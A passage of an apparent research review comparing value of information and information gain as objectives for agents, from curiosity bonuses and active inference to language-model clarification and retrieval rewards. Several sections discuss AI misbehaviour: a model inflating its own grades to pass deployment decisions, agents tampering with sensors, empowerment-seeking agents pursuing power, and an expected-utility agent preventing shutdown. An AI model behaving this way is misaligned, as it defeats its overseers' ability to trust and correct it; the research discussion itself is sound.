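Separating the grade from the reward therefore helped, but Africa and Ting warn that it may not be enough for more capable models. A model that infers that people will use its grades to decide whether to deploy it has an incentive to inflate them, even if they don't affect its training reward. Their experiment doesn't test this, and it studies a very simple form of cheating, writing down a high number.

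One possible solution is to calculate utility from the agent's model of its environment rather than from its observations, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes. A robot built this way wouldn't gain by making a gauge read "sound", because its model would include the tampering. But this depends on the model being right, and the robot may have had to learn it from the same gauge.

### Rewarding knowledge alone

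Ring and Orseau's argument suggests a different solution: give the agent no aim except to learn. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes such an agent, which needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. Because it doesn't prefer one answer to another, it has no reason to arrange for a particular one.

The claim that the agent avoids the delusion box holds only under certain conditions. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments aren't complete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says the argument about knowledge requires that the agent can't predict its environment and that the box can't produce random observations. If the box could toss coins, an agent that seeks surprising observations might find the box more interesting than the world.

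Random noise is a problem for such an agent even without a box. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes agents that seek entropy from agents that seek information about how their environment works. Suppose the robot can either listen for a rattle or toss a fair coin. The coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the rattle 0.68 bits, so an entropy-seeking robot would toss the coin forever. But tossing a coin that the robot knows to be fair provides no information about the pump, while listening provides 0.1 bits, so an information-seeking robot would listen. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two kinds of agent behave alike in environments without randomness, so the difference is easy to overlook.

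Rewarding information gain stops an agent from seeking out noise, but it doesn't make the agent seek information that is useful for its task. The robot would still ask about the supplier before asking about the crack, and it might run a cracked pump to see how it breaks, because its reward doesn't include the loss of 30. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats knowledge seeking as one of many utility functions that an AIXI-like agent could have.

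An agent that is curious about everything may also want to control everything. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) examines agents that value empowerment, which is roughly how much their actions can affect what they later observe. Such an agent prefers places where it has many possible actions and a lot left to discover. The paper argues that this can lead it to seek power for its own sake, not just as a means to some other reward. An agent that learns by experiment has a similar reason to want more things to experiment with, although empowerment isn't the same as knowledge.

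A narrower proposal is to have the agent learn what people want, and to rely on its uncertainty about this to keep it cautious. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post by michaelcohen on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that uncertainty alone won't do this. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the pump on or off. Running it is worth 10 if the owner wants it on and −8 if the owner wants it off, and shutting it down is worth 0 either way. If the owner can answer a question, the robot should ask first, since that is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and running the pump now is worth only 1. If nobody can answer, the robot should run the pump at once, though it is just as uncertain.

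michaelcohen concludes that what makes the agent cautious is the information it expects to gain about its utility function. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the expected gain shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The post says that it shrinks "pretty fast". Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that the theorem it cites establishes only that the gain eventually disappears, and michaelcohen agreed that the speed wasn't shown there. But even a slow decline leaves the same problem, which is that an agent may stop expecting to learn before it has learned the right goal.

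Shah sees two greater difficulties. The agent needs to begin with a list of possible goals that includes the true one, and it needs a rule for using human behaviour as evidence about those goals. The designers have to choose this rule, because the agent can't check it against the world the way it could test a camera's error rate. michaelcohen agrees, and adds that the agent must not be able to game the rule. If both difficulties were overcome, Shah would be content for the agent to maximise expected utility, even though it would then prevent people from switching it off.

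## Can one objective combine relevance and utility?

An agent can score a question by both standards at once. The simplest way is to add them:

score = value of information + *w* × information gain

The weight *w* is the amount of utility the agent would give up for one bit. Tests A and B, which the two standards rank in opposite orders, then score as follows:

| | Value of information | Information gain (bits) | Score if *w* = 10 | Score if *w* = 200 |
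|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0 | 0.059 | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| Test B | 1 | 0.047 | 1.5 | 10.4 |

The robot switches from test B to test A when 0.059*w* exceeds 1 + 0.047*w*, which happens when *w* is above about 80 units of utility per bit. That is a very high value for *w*, since a full inspection yields 0.72 bits and is worth 6 units, or about 8 units per bit.

A much smaller weight can still do harm. If the target covers the pump's maker as well as its condition, asking about the crack scores 6 + 0.72*w* and asking about the supplier scores 3*w*, so the robot asks about the supplier once *w* is above 2.6. Even a weight too low to change the ranking makes the robot give up too much for a test. At *w* = 10, it would give up 0.59 for test A, which is worth nothing to it.

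### Bonuses and noise

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which acts earn reward. If rewards are rare, it may never come across one, so designers often add a bonus for exploring. Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, write the total as

*r*(*s*) + β × bonus(*s*)

where *r*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and β is the weight. They point out that the choice of bonus usually rests on heuristics. One bonus with a firmer basis is 1/√*n*(*s*), where *n*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state so far. The likely error in an average of *n* observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so an agent with this bonus treats each state as about as good as it could plausibly be. This also gives β a meaning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a β of 1.22 leaves at most a 5% chance that a state's true average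 reward is above the estimate plus the bonus. Most bonuses have no such interpretation, and the designer has to pick a weight that seems to work.

Another popular bonus is the agent's own error in predicting what it sees. Programs that received only this bonus learned to play many Atari games, according to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). The weakness of this bonus is that it also rewards watching random events. Even an agent with a perfect model of its surroundings can't predict a coin toss, so its average bonus for watching one never shrinks. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that finds a television showing random pictures and never leaves it. In the 2018 study, adding such a television to a maze drastically slowed learning, though with enough training the agents sometimes still reached the goal consistently.

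*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the bonus and this problem to 1991, along with the first remedy, which was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that rewarding the fall after a single update can do worse than moving at random, because noise produces falls unrelated to learning. A 2017 method counted only features of the scene that the agent could affect, but it fails when the agent has a remote control for the television.

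A bonus for information gain about a stated target avoids the trap. Information gain is the entropy of the observation minus the average entropy it would still have if the agent knew the target. The subtraction removes what *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that no amount of data can reduce, so a robot that seeks information about the pump would listen for a rattle rather than toss a coin.

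If the robot's target is the whole state of the room, including a coin under a cup, it can gain one bit by tossing the coin and looking under the cup, then repeat the process. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes a similar point about a method that would ignore a television flipping between a few fixed pictures but could watch an endless series of new ones forever. It interprets exploration bonuses as estimates of the value of information, so an agent stuck in front of a television is exploiting a bad estimate. It considers rewarding only *changes* in prediction error as one repair. The agent then gains reward by turning towards the television and loses reward by turning away, but it can't keep gaining reward by watching.

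### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory that comes from neuroscience, puts both standards into one formula. The agent represents its goals as a probability distribution P̃ over observations, in which the observations it wants are the most probable. It then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common form:

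G = −E[log P̃(*o*)] − E[D(*o*)]

Here E is the average over the observations *o* that the plan might produce, and D(*o*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state before and after *o*. The first term, the pragmatic one, is lower for plans that make wanted observations likely. The second, the epistemic one, depends on the average divergence, which is the information gain, so G is lower for plans from which the agent learns more.

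Proponents add the two terms without a weight because both are logarithms of probabilities and so share a unit. They also derive the sum from a single principle, that living things act to keep their free energy low. Free energy, in this theory, is an upper limit on how surprising an agent's observations are. An agent that follows the principle should therefore expect its own plans to keep free energy low in future. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function" and relates it to experimental design and control theory.

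But an engineer who starts from payoffs still has to choose a weight. The natural way to turn utilities into P̃ is to make P̃(*o*) proportional to *e*^(λ × utility), where a larger λ makes P̃ favour good outcomes more strongly. Wei shows that minimising expected free energy then amounts to maximising utility plus 1/λ times the information gain. If the robot values the tests correctly, it will switch from test B to test A when λ falls below about 0.009, which is equivalent to the earlier figure of 80 units per bit. A proponent can reply that P̃ isn't arbitrary for an animal, because it describes the conditions in which the animal normally lives, but that doesn't help an engineer choose P̃ for a pump.

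Critics also doubt that the epistemic term follows from the free energy principle. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) applied the ordinary formula for free energy to a future moment and averaged over what the agent might observe. The result contains the same information gain as expected free energy, but with the opposite sign. Ordinary free energy penalises an agent for moving its beliefs further than the data require, so an agent that minimised this version would pursue its goals while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is present "by construction". *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that expected free energy isn't reliably an upper or a lower limit on expected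 surprise.

The formula can still be useful. Millidge and colleagues accept that an information term helps agents explore, and they propose another objective that keeps it, the divergence between the agent's predicted and desired futures. But their criticism refutes the claim that the principle *requires* agents to seek information, and that claim was the main reason to prefer this sum to any other.

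### Information about the best act

Information-directed sampling divides instead of adding. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, designed it for agents that choose repeatedly and learn from the results. In each period the agent minimises

(expected regret)² / (information gain about which act is best)

Regret is the difference between what the best act would earn and what the chosen act earns. Suppose the robot decides every day what to do with the same pump, and running the pump reveals whether it is cracked. If the robot knew whether the pump was cracked, it would earn 8 a day on average. Running the pump without knowing earns 2 on average, so its expected regret is 8 − 2 = 6. Leaving it off earns 0, so its expected regret is 8.

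| Today's choice | Expected regret | Information about the best act (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | 6 | 0.72 | 50 |
| Leave it off and inspect it | 8 | 0.72 | 89 |
| Leave it off and do test A | 8 | 0.059 | 1,080 |
| Leave it off and do test B | 8 | 0.047 | 1,370 |
| Leave it off and ask who made it | 8 | 0 | infinite |

The robot runs the pump, which is sensible because it learns as much as it would from an inspection and earns more on average. The rule needs no weight. Multiplying every utility by ten would multiply every ratio by a hundred and leave the ranking unchanged.

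The square is there because it allows a guarantee:

1. Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ. The expected regret in any period is then at most the square root of Γ times the information gained in that period.
2. All the information the agent ever gains about the best act can't exceed its initial uncertainty about it, H.
3. Over *T* periods, the limit on total regret is highest when the information arrives evenly, so total expected regret is at most √(Γ × H × *T*).

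Average regret per period is therefore at most √(Γ × H / *T*), which shrinks towards zero as the agent goes on choosing.

This measure counts only information relevant to the choice. It gives no value to learning the supplier's name, or to telling a hairline crack from a wide one if the robot should shut the pump down either way. But "the best act" here means the act that would be best with full knowledge, and for this pump that depends only on whether it is cracked. The rule therefore still ranks test A above test B, which makes sense if evidence can accumulate over many days, but not if the robot gets one test and one decision.

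### Pragmatic Curiosity

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, go back to a weighted sum, which they derive from expected free energy, but treat the weight as something to control. Their agent chooses the query with the highest value of

β × (information gain about a chosen unknown) − (expected shortfall from the goal)

It resets β before each query. It first divides each informative query's expected shortfall by its information gain and takes a high percentile of these ratios (the 75th by default). This is roughly the weight at which information gain can offset expected shortfall. It then multiplies that weight by a constant and by the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains. If the weight stays at 4 and the constant is 1, β starts at 4 and falls to 2 when half the uncertainty is gone.

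Li and colleagues first tested the method on three simulated monitoring tasks. In each, the agent could take eight measurements from a grid of 400 locations. In the first two it had to decide where to send a team to deal with the source of a plume, and in the second of these, mistakes near certain places cost more. In the third it had to choose two of six suspected leaks to repair. The goal term in these tasks was the expected reduction in the loss from the final decision, which is the value of information looking one measurement ahead. Two of the baselines were therefore the pure forms of utility and relevance. The figures below are the expected loss remaining, averaged over the eight measurements and 20 runs, so lower is better:

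| Rule | Find the source | Find it, unequal costs | Choose leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted β | 0.0072 | 0.0360 | 16.4 |
| β fixed at 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 14.9 |
| Value of information alone | 0.0118 | 0.0357 | 15.6 |
| Information gain alone | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 24.5 |
| Information-directed sampling | 0.0120 | 0.0370 | 22.2 |
| Random | 0.0245 | 0.0522 | 35.0 |

The combination clearly helped in the first task, where the agent began with a strong belief in the wrong location. Its average expected loss was 39% lower than that of the value of information alone. In the second task, the best fixed weight was zero, and the value of information alone did as well as the adjusted rule. In the third, the fixed weight had the best average, but neither it nor the value of information alone differed significantly from the adjusted rule.

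The row for the fixed weight shows how much the results depend on the units of the loss. In the first two tasks, where losses are small fractions, a β of 5 gave the same results as information gain alone because the bonus far outweighed everything else. In the third, where losses run into the tens, the same β was the best of the five values tested. Adjusting β reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Of 27 settings of the adjustable rule, 12 came within 5% of the best such setting for their task, compared with 3 of 15 fixed weights. But Li and colleagues used a different range of settings for the leaks task because they judged that it needed more curiosity.

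The next tests were searches for varied discoveries. In one, the agent knew a single active drug molecule and could test 50 more from a pool of 1,040 to find active molecules in as many new chemical families as possible. The combined rule found them in 9.75 new families on average, compared with 7.40 for information gain alone and 2.00 for a rule that pursued only the expected coverage of the next test. Information-directed sampling reached fewer families (7.95) but found more active molecules in them (21.3 against 15.0). The combined rule also had the highest average scores in searches for superconductors and cable defects, though its lead for superconductors wasn't statistically significant.

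In the last group of tasks, the agent didn't know the goal. It proposed two designs at a time, saw how each performed and learned which one better matched a hidden preference. In an electricity-network planning task, pursuing the current estimate of the preference gave an average final score of −1.95, and pursuing information alone gave −1.83, both worse than choosing at random (−1.25). Pursuing the estimated preference with a bonus for information about the preference itself scored 5.92. In a car-safety task, however, the version with no information terms did as well as the full version.

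### Is the extra term redundant?

A planner that correctly predicts its own later choices already values information correctly. For the pump whose two valves have to match, it calculates that learning both positions is worth 5, so it needs no bonus to start asking. A one-step planner does need a bonus, and the bonus has to reward information about the right thing. Learning the first valve's position yields 1 bit about the positions but none about whether they match, so information-directed sampling would assign no value to that first question either.

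Wei makes the argument precise by comparing an ideal planner with a naive one that plans as if it would never update its beliefs again. The standard form of active inference plans in the naive way, and Wei thinks its epistemic term partly makes up for this. The pump example shows how limited this correction can be. A naive robot expects to run the pump after either test, so it values both plans at 2. Any positive bonus for information gives it a reason to test, but it will always choose test A.

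Wei also proves that the epistemic term lowers an upper limit on how far the agent can fall short of the ideal planner. This is limited support, because lowering this limit doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall, and the proof assumes that every act yields at least 2.9 bits of information, about four times the robot's entire uncertainty about the pump's condition.

A newer, recursive form of active inference does plan for its own updating. Wei notes that it would match the ideal planner if it left out the information term, which can now distract it. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that when P̃ becomes so sharp that only reward matters, the standard form maximises reward only one step ahead, while the recursive form does so over any finite number of steps. Both results suggest that the information term substitutes for foresight.

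Defenders can accept this and reply that real agents need a substitute. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that efficient methods exist for exact planning when the environment is known and fully observable, but not when it is unknown or partly hidden. Nakamura (2021), in *Information seeking criteria*, calls the economic value of information optimal but generally intractable, because it depends on all future rewards, costs and probabilities. Simpler criteria need only the present situation and the next, though each works well only for some problems.

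The difficulty of planning isn't by itself a reason to choose information gain as the substitute. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose training a small, low-compute model to predict how useful each search, tool call or line of reasoning would be to a larger model, and correcting the predictions as results come in. The small model could predict information gain, but also other kinds of usefulness. When an agent faces many similar decisions, training such a model seems a more direct remedy than adding a bonus for information gain.

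Defenders also argue that agents misjudge their goals and face tasks nobody foresaw. The electricity task supports the first claim, since an agent that trusted its first estimate of the preference did badly. An ideal planner would have treated the preference as unknown too, but somebody has to think of including it. For unforeseen tasks, *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (Monosov, 2026) proposes scoring a question by a weighted sum of the uncertainty it removes now, the resources it uses, its later usefulness (including the new questions it opens up) and the value of leaving it open. The weights can change with experience, so an agent used to quick, easy answers may come to neglect slower questions. The framework has no data behind it yet. A critic could say that later usefulness is just the value of information over a longer period, and that an agent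 able to estimate it well would have little need for the term that measures immediate uncertainty reduction.

Li and colleagues' results are consistent with both positions. No rule in their monitoring tasks planned all eight measurements together, so the results show that a bonus can help a short-sighted planner, which the critics never denied. On the last measurement there is only one step to plan, so if the agent's probabilities and losses are right, the value of information gives the best choice and a bonus can only make it worse. But the bonus's weight in their method, β, falls with uncertainty rather than with the number of measurements left. In the plume task with unequal costs, the final expected loss was 0.021 for the agent that used the value of information alone and 0.029 for the agent with the adjusted weight. A weight that reached zero by the final measurement would at least keep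 the bonus from causing a mistake there.

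## How do language-model agents decide what to ask or look up?

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that an assistant should ask its user only about things that would change the help it gives. By that standard, a robot that will run a pump regardless of who made it shouldn't ask the operator about the manufacturer. Applying the standard requires an agent to predict how each possible answer would affect its choice. Agents built on language models usually get these predictions by prompting the model, so the quality of their questions is limited by how well the model estimates what it doesn't know.

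### Asking when the answer is worth the interruption

In Dong and colleagues' method, the model estimates what the user might want, how the user might reply to each question, and how each reply would change those estimates. The agent uses these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, then subtracts a penalty for asking it. It asks the question with the highest score, recalculates after the user replies, and acts once no question scores above zero.

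The method scores questions rather than individual replies, so it has no built-in preference for favorable replies. The experimenters set the penalty for asking, which is the same for every question.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the guessing games, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases. In a flight task, it saw a user's choices from five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In a shopping task, it had to buy a product after the researchers had removed details from the request. They compared the method with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to ask, or asked until their confidence reached a threshold.

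These are Gemini's combined scores on the two guessing games, compared with the best rival after a search over nine settings:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best rival | What the best rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
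| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

The best setting for the competing methods changed with the cost, while the value-of-information agent needed no tuning. Across all the tasks, it matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions.

In the last row of the table, the agent finished below 0, although it could have scored about 0 by guessing at once. It asked only when it expected the answer to raise its score by more than asking would lower it, so with accurate estimates it shouldn't have expected to finish below 0. Unless it was unlucky, it overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where the correct answer was worth ten times as much.

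Errors can also arise when the model re-estimates its probabilities after a simulated reply. The new probabilities, averaged over the possible replies, should equal the current ones, but a prompted model may not follow this rule. Suppose the robot's model lowers the probability of a crack from 0.2 to 0.1 whichever supplier is named. Running the pump then seems to be worth 6 instead of 2 after every answer, so the supplier question gets a value of 4 although it is worthless. If every name instead raised the probability to 0.3, the question would get a value of −2, which is impossible for an agent that updates correctly. An agent could detect both errors by checking whether its simulated updates average to its current probabilities.

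### Writing the questions and pricing the user's effort

Dong and colleagues used a predefined set of questions in their experiments. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR that writes its own. When a user asks something ambiguous, REVOIR has a language model:

1. propose five things the user might mean, and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation (REVOIR rescales these scores into probabilities);
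2. write five candidate questions based on those possibilities;
3. simulate one reply to each question for each possible meaning, and update the probabilities after each reply;
4. draft the answer it would then give, and grade it from 0 to 1 against the possible meanings.

REVOIR scores each question by averaging its grades and subtracting the user's effort. It asks the highest-scoring question if that score is higher than the value of answering immediately.

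The user sets one word limit for messages they read and another for messages they write. A message within its limit has no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. If the reading limit is 100 words, a 150-word message has a penalty of 0.5, half the value of a perfect answer. This is more flexible than a fixed penalty per question, but it ignores the interruption itself, so an agent could ask ten short questions and get short replies without any penalty.

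Answering immediately can also bring in information, because the user may correct a bad answer. REVOIR accounts for this by adding the expected grade of a second attempt, minus the effort of writing the correction, to the value of answering now. To save computation, it assumes that the chance of a correction is 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning. If the model gives that meaning a probability of 0.7, the estimated chance of a correction is 30%, regardless of the answer given. If the model is overconfident, this estimate will be too low.

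This feature changed the agent's behaviour in a sensible way. When users could correct its answers, REVOIR running on Llama-3.1-8B needed fewer questions and corrections combined than the number of questions it needed when its first answer was final. Every other method needed more. But relying on corrections is reasonable only if mistakes are easy to undo, as they are in a written answer but may not be with a booked flight.

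In a second set of tests, an agent did cooking tasks in a simulated household without knowing the user's preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked only one-eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%. An agent that earlier researchers had trained specifically to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR's lead over the agent that always asked depended on the examples, so it probably came from better guesses about users as well as better questions.

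All the users in these tests were simulated. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR predicted replies using a different model and different prompts from those used to simulate the users, which partly guards against the agent simply predicting its own output. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step.

### Asking by information gain instead

Several other language-model agents, including one for the game Battleship, choose questions by expected information gain. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, such agents often keep asking until they reach a fixed budget or a confidence threshold. They built a version of REVOIR called REIGN to isolate the effect of this criterion. REIGN scores a question by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning. It uses the same kind of beliefs as REVOIR and the same penalties for sending messages, but it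 doesn't account for whether asking would improve the final answer. If two readings of a request call for nearly the same answer, REIGN may still ask which one the user intended.

The tests used ambiguous factual queries, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B when the first answer was final:

| Method | Questions per query | Grade |
|---|---|---|
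| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, lowest word limits | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REIGN, highest word limits | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Ask until sure enough of the meaning | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Prompted to reason and then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| The same, with a vote among 20 attempts | 5.63 | 0.564 |

At its highest limits, REIGN asked about nine questions and did no better than REVOIR with two. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the agent that asked until it was sure enough got grades close to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. One would expect this waste from an agent that values information whether or not it is useful.

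The differences in grade are small, partly because asking couldn't help much on this test. Answers given without any questions scored about 0.50 to 0.56, and Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.62 when it paraphrased the reference answer. With a similar number of questions, the simple prompted agent did nearly as well as REVOIR, which scored 0.544 with 3.95 questions. The vote among 20 attempts scored highest, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that such voting used up to two to four times as many tokens as REVOIR.

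REVOIR's advantage over simple prompting was clearer with GPT-5.4-mini. The prompted agents seldom asked questions, and they asked even fewer when reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than deciding whether to ask.

Information gain did slightly better in one comparison, though it took more of the user's time. When users could correct Llama-3.1-8B's answers, REIGN's best grade was 0.58, with 6.9 questions and corrections per query, while REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6. REIGN may have scored higher because REVOIR looks only one question ahead and relies on the model to grade its own drafts, which information gain doesn't require.

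But both methods rely on the model's list of possible meanings and their probabilities, so neither protects an agent from miscalibrated beliefs. If the model is nearly certain of the wrong meaning, REIGN will estimate that asking would remove little uncertainty, and REVOIR that it would bring little gain. An agent using either method is then likely to answer the wrong question.

### Passages on the topic and passages that help

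An agent can often look something up instead of asking. Retrieval systems usually start by finding passages that resemble the query. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without those passages shows how much they help.

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, report figures that allow this comparison. They tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B on seven sets of questions, with and without standard retrieval. The last four sets require the model to combine several facts:

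| Question set | Correct without retrieval (%) | Correct with retrieval (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10.6 | 34.8 | +24.2 |
| TriviaQA | 28.8 | 54.4 | +25.6 |
| PopQA | 10.8 | 38.7 | +27.9 |
| HotpotQA | 14.9 | 25.5 | +10.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 24.4 | 22.6 | −1.8 |
| MuSiQue | 2.0 | 4.7 | +2.7 |
| Bamboogle | 2.4 | 8.0 | +5.6 |

Retrieval helped a lot when one fact was enough but much less when the model had to combine facts, and on one set of questions accuracy fell. On Bamboogle, the same model answered 23.2% of questions correctly when it reasoned step by step without retrieval, nearly three times its score with standard retrieval. These scores are averages over whole question sets, so they don't show how many retrieved passages were on topic but unhelpful.

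An example from Hu and colleagues shows why combining facts is harder. A user asks where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. A page about the album names the band, Buzzcocks, but the model needs a second page to learn that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Hu and colleagues measured how much each page raised the model's probability of the correct answer. The second page typically helped more than the first, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The first page is much more useful as a step towards the second than it is alone.

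Finding enough information doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. On WebDetective, a benchmark that requires long searches, the 3-billion-parameter search model Search-R1 scored 0.88 for the sufficiency of its knowledge, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5-Chat. But Search-R1 answered only 26.5% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, slightly fewer than GPT-5-Chat's 29.5%.

### Rewarding useful searches

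When a model is rewarded in training only for correct final answers, it is hard to tell which of its searches helped. Hu and colleagues' training method, InfoReasoner, adds a reward for each search. The model answers the question 12 times without the retrieved evidence and 12 times with it. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". Adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group gives an estimate of the probability that the first model assigns to that meaning.

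Rewarding a search by how much it reduces entropy could reward it for making the model confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives Bolton a probability of 0.2 and Manchester and Leeds 0.4 each. A misleading page then raises Manchester to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0.05 each. Entropy falls from 1.52 to 0.57 bits, so the reward would be 0.95 even though the page led the model to the wrong city.

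Hu and colleagues therefore use the known correct answer during training. The reward for a search is

log P(correct answer | with evidence) − log P(correct answer | without evidence)

In the example, the reward is log₂(0.05/0.2) = −2 bits. It is calculated for each search result, not for each question. It still uses the model's own probabilities, but confidence in a wrong answer now lowers the reward instead of raising it. This protection applies only during training, because the correct answer isn't available when the model is in use and the model has to rely on the search habits it has learned.

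The total reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a weight λ times the average reward per search. Hu and colleagues tried six weights with the 3-billion-parameter model:

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 29.9 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 34.6 | 30.4 | 32.0 |

Every positive weight did better than no search reward, which is good evidence that the reward helps. The evidence for 0.6 in particular is weaker, because accuracy goes up and down as the weight λ rises, which looks more like noise than a smooth trade-off. The main results also come from the same seven question sets used to compare the weights.

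With λ at 0.6, the smaller version of InfoReasoner averaged 34.6%, compared with 30.1% for the best version of Search-R1 at that size. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 39.1%, and the next-best method averaged 36.9%. The smaller version did poorly on Bamboogle, however, scoring 14.4% when another retrieval method scored 32.0%. On WebDetective, it was correct on 30.0% of first attempts, compared with 26.5% for Search-R1.

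Hu and colleagues justify rewarding each search partly by proving that the reductions in uncertainty from successive steps add up to the total reduction. The reward they use in training is an average over searches, not a sum, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. A necessary search that earns little or no reward lowers the average, even if a later search depends on it. The reward for the final answer has to make up for this.

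### Finding a memory and crediting the look

An agent can also look up its own past observations. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to replace a control board in an unfamiliar appliance. The connectors are identical, so the robot must look at where each cable goes before unplugging it. Hundreds of steps later, it needs to find the image it took then among thousands of others. It also has to learn that looking was worthwhile even though the benefit came much later, a problem called credit assignment.

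Strauss and colleagues propose using the value of information for both. The robot would first use complete records of earlier attempts to learn how well each act tends to turn out. It would then hide parts of those records and learn to make the same predictions from what remains. An observation's value is the difference in expected return between the act the robot would choose with it and the act it would choose without it.

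To credit the robot for looking, the method estimates the value from the position the robot was in just before it looked. It therefore scores the question, averaging over everything the robot might have seen. To choose memories, it would ideally score the answers, judging each memory in light of the whole record. But the method is meant to avoid the work of searching the whole record, so Strauss and colleagues suggest judging further memories using only those the robot has already retrieved, which again means estimating what a memory might contain.

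Both uses allow for observations that are valuable only together. The robot would choose memories as a set, subtracting a fixed penalty for each, and two observations that jointly improve a decision would both earn credit. If several observations show the same thing, the earliest gets the credit. The credit then sets a minimum for the robot's estimate of how useful it was to look, so it doesn't have to wait for the eventual reward to propagate back through hundreds of steps.

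Strauss and colleagues prove that this minimum never exceeds the true value if all the quantities are exact. But learned estimates contain errors, and choosing the highest of several tends to pick one that is too high. The robot could then learn to look at things for no good reason. The method does not rely on a language model's stated confidence, but it depends just as much on the accuracy of the robot's learned estimates.

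They haven't yet implemented the estimates or tested whether they improve learning. Their pilot used an ordinary reward to train an agent that moves through its memories step by step. The task was to remember a cue in a grid world. The agent reached an average return of 0.95 after 0.59 million steps, compared with 0.94 million steps for an agent that retrieved memories by their absolute position and 1.38 million steps for one with no retrieval. The agent with no retrieval still solved the task. One of its strategies was to turn right and back every two steps if it had seen a particular cue, so that its recent movements served as a reminder. The pilot suggests that retrieval can speed up learning, but it isn't evidence about the value-of-information method.

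### Choosing what to tell someone who asks

When someone else asks the question, an agent has to decide which facts belong in the reply. Suppose a customer asks a barista for iced tea, and the café has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" answers the question, but most people would mention the iced coffee. Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, study replies of this kind. In their model, the barista first infers what the customer probably wants from the fact that she asked for iced tea, and then tends to choose a reply with a high score:

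score = (1 − β) × informativeness + β × value to the customer − cost of mentioning each drink

A reply's informativeness is how close it brings the customer's beliefs to the barista's. Its value to the customer is the expected utility of what she chooses after hearing it. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* similarly treats relevance as a remark's ability to increase the listener's reward.

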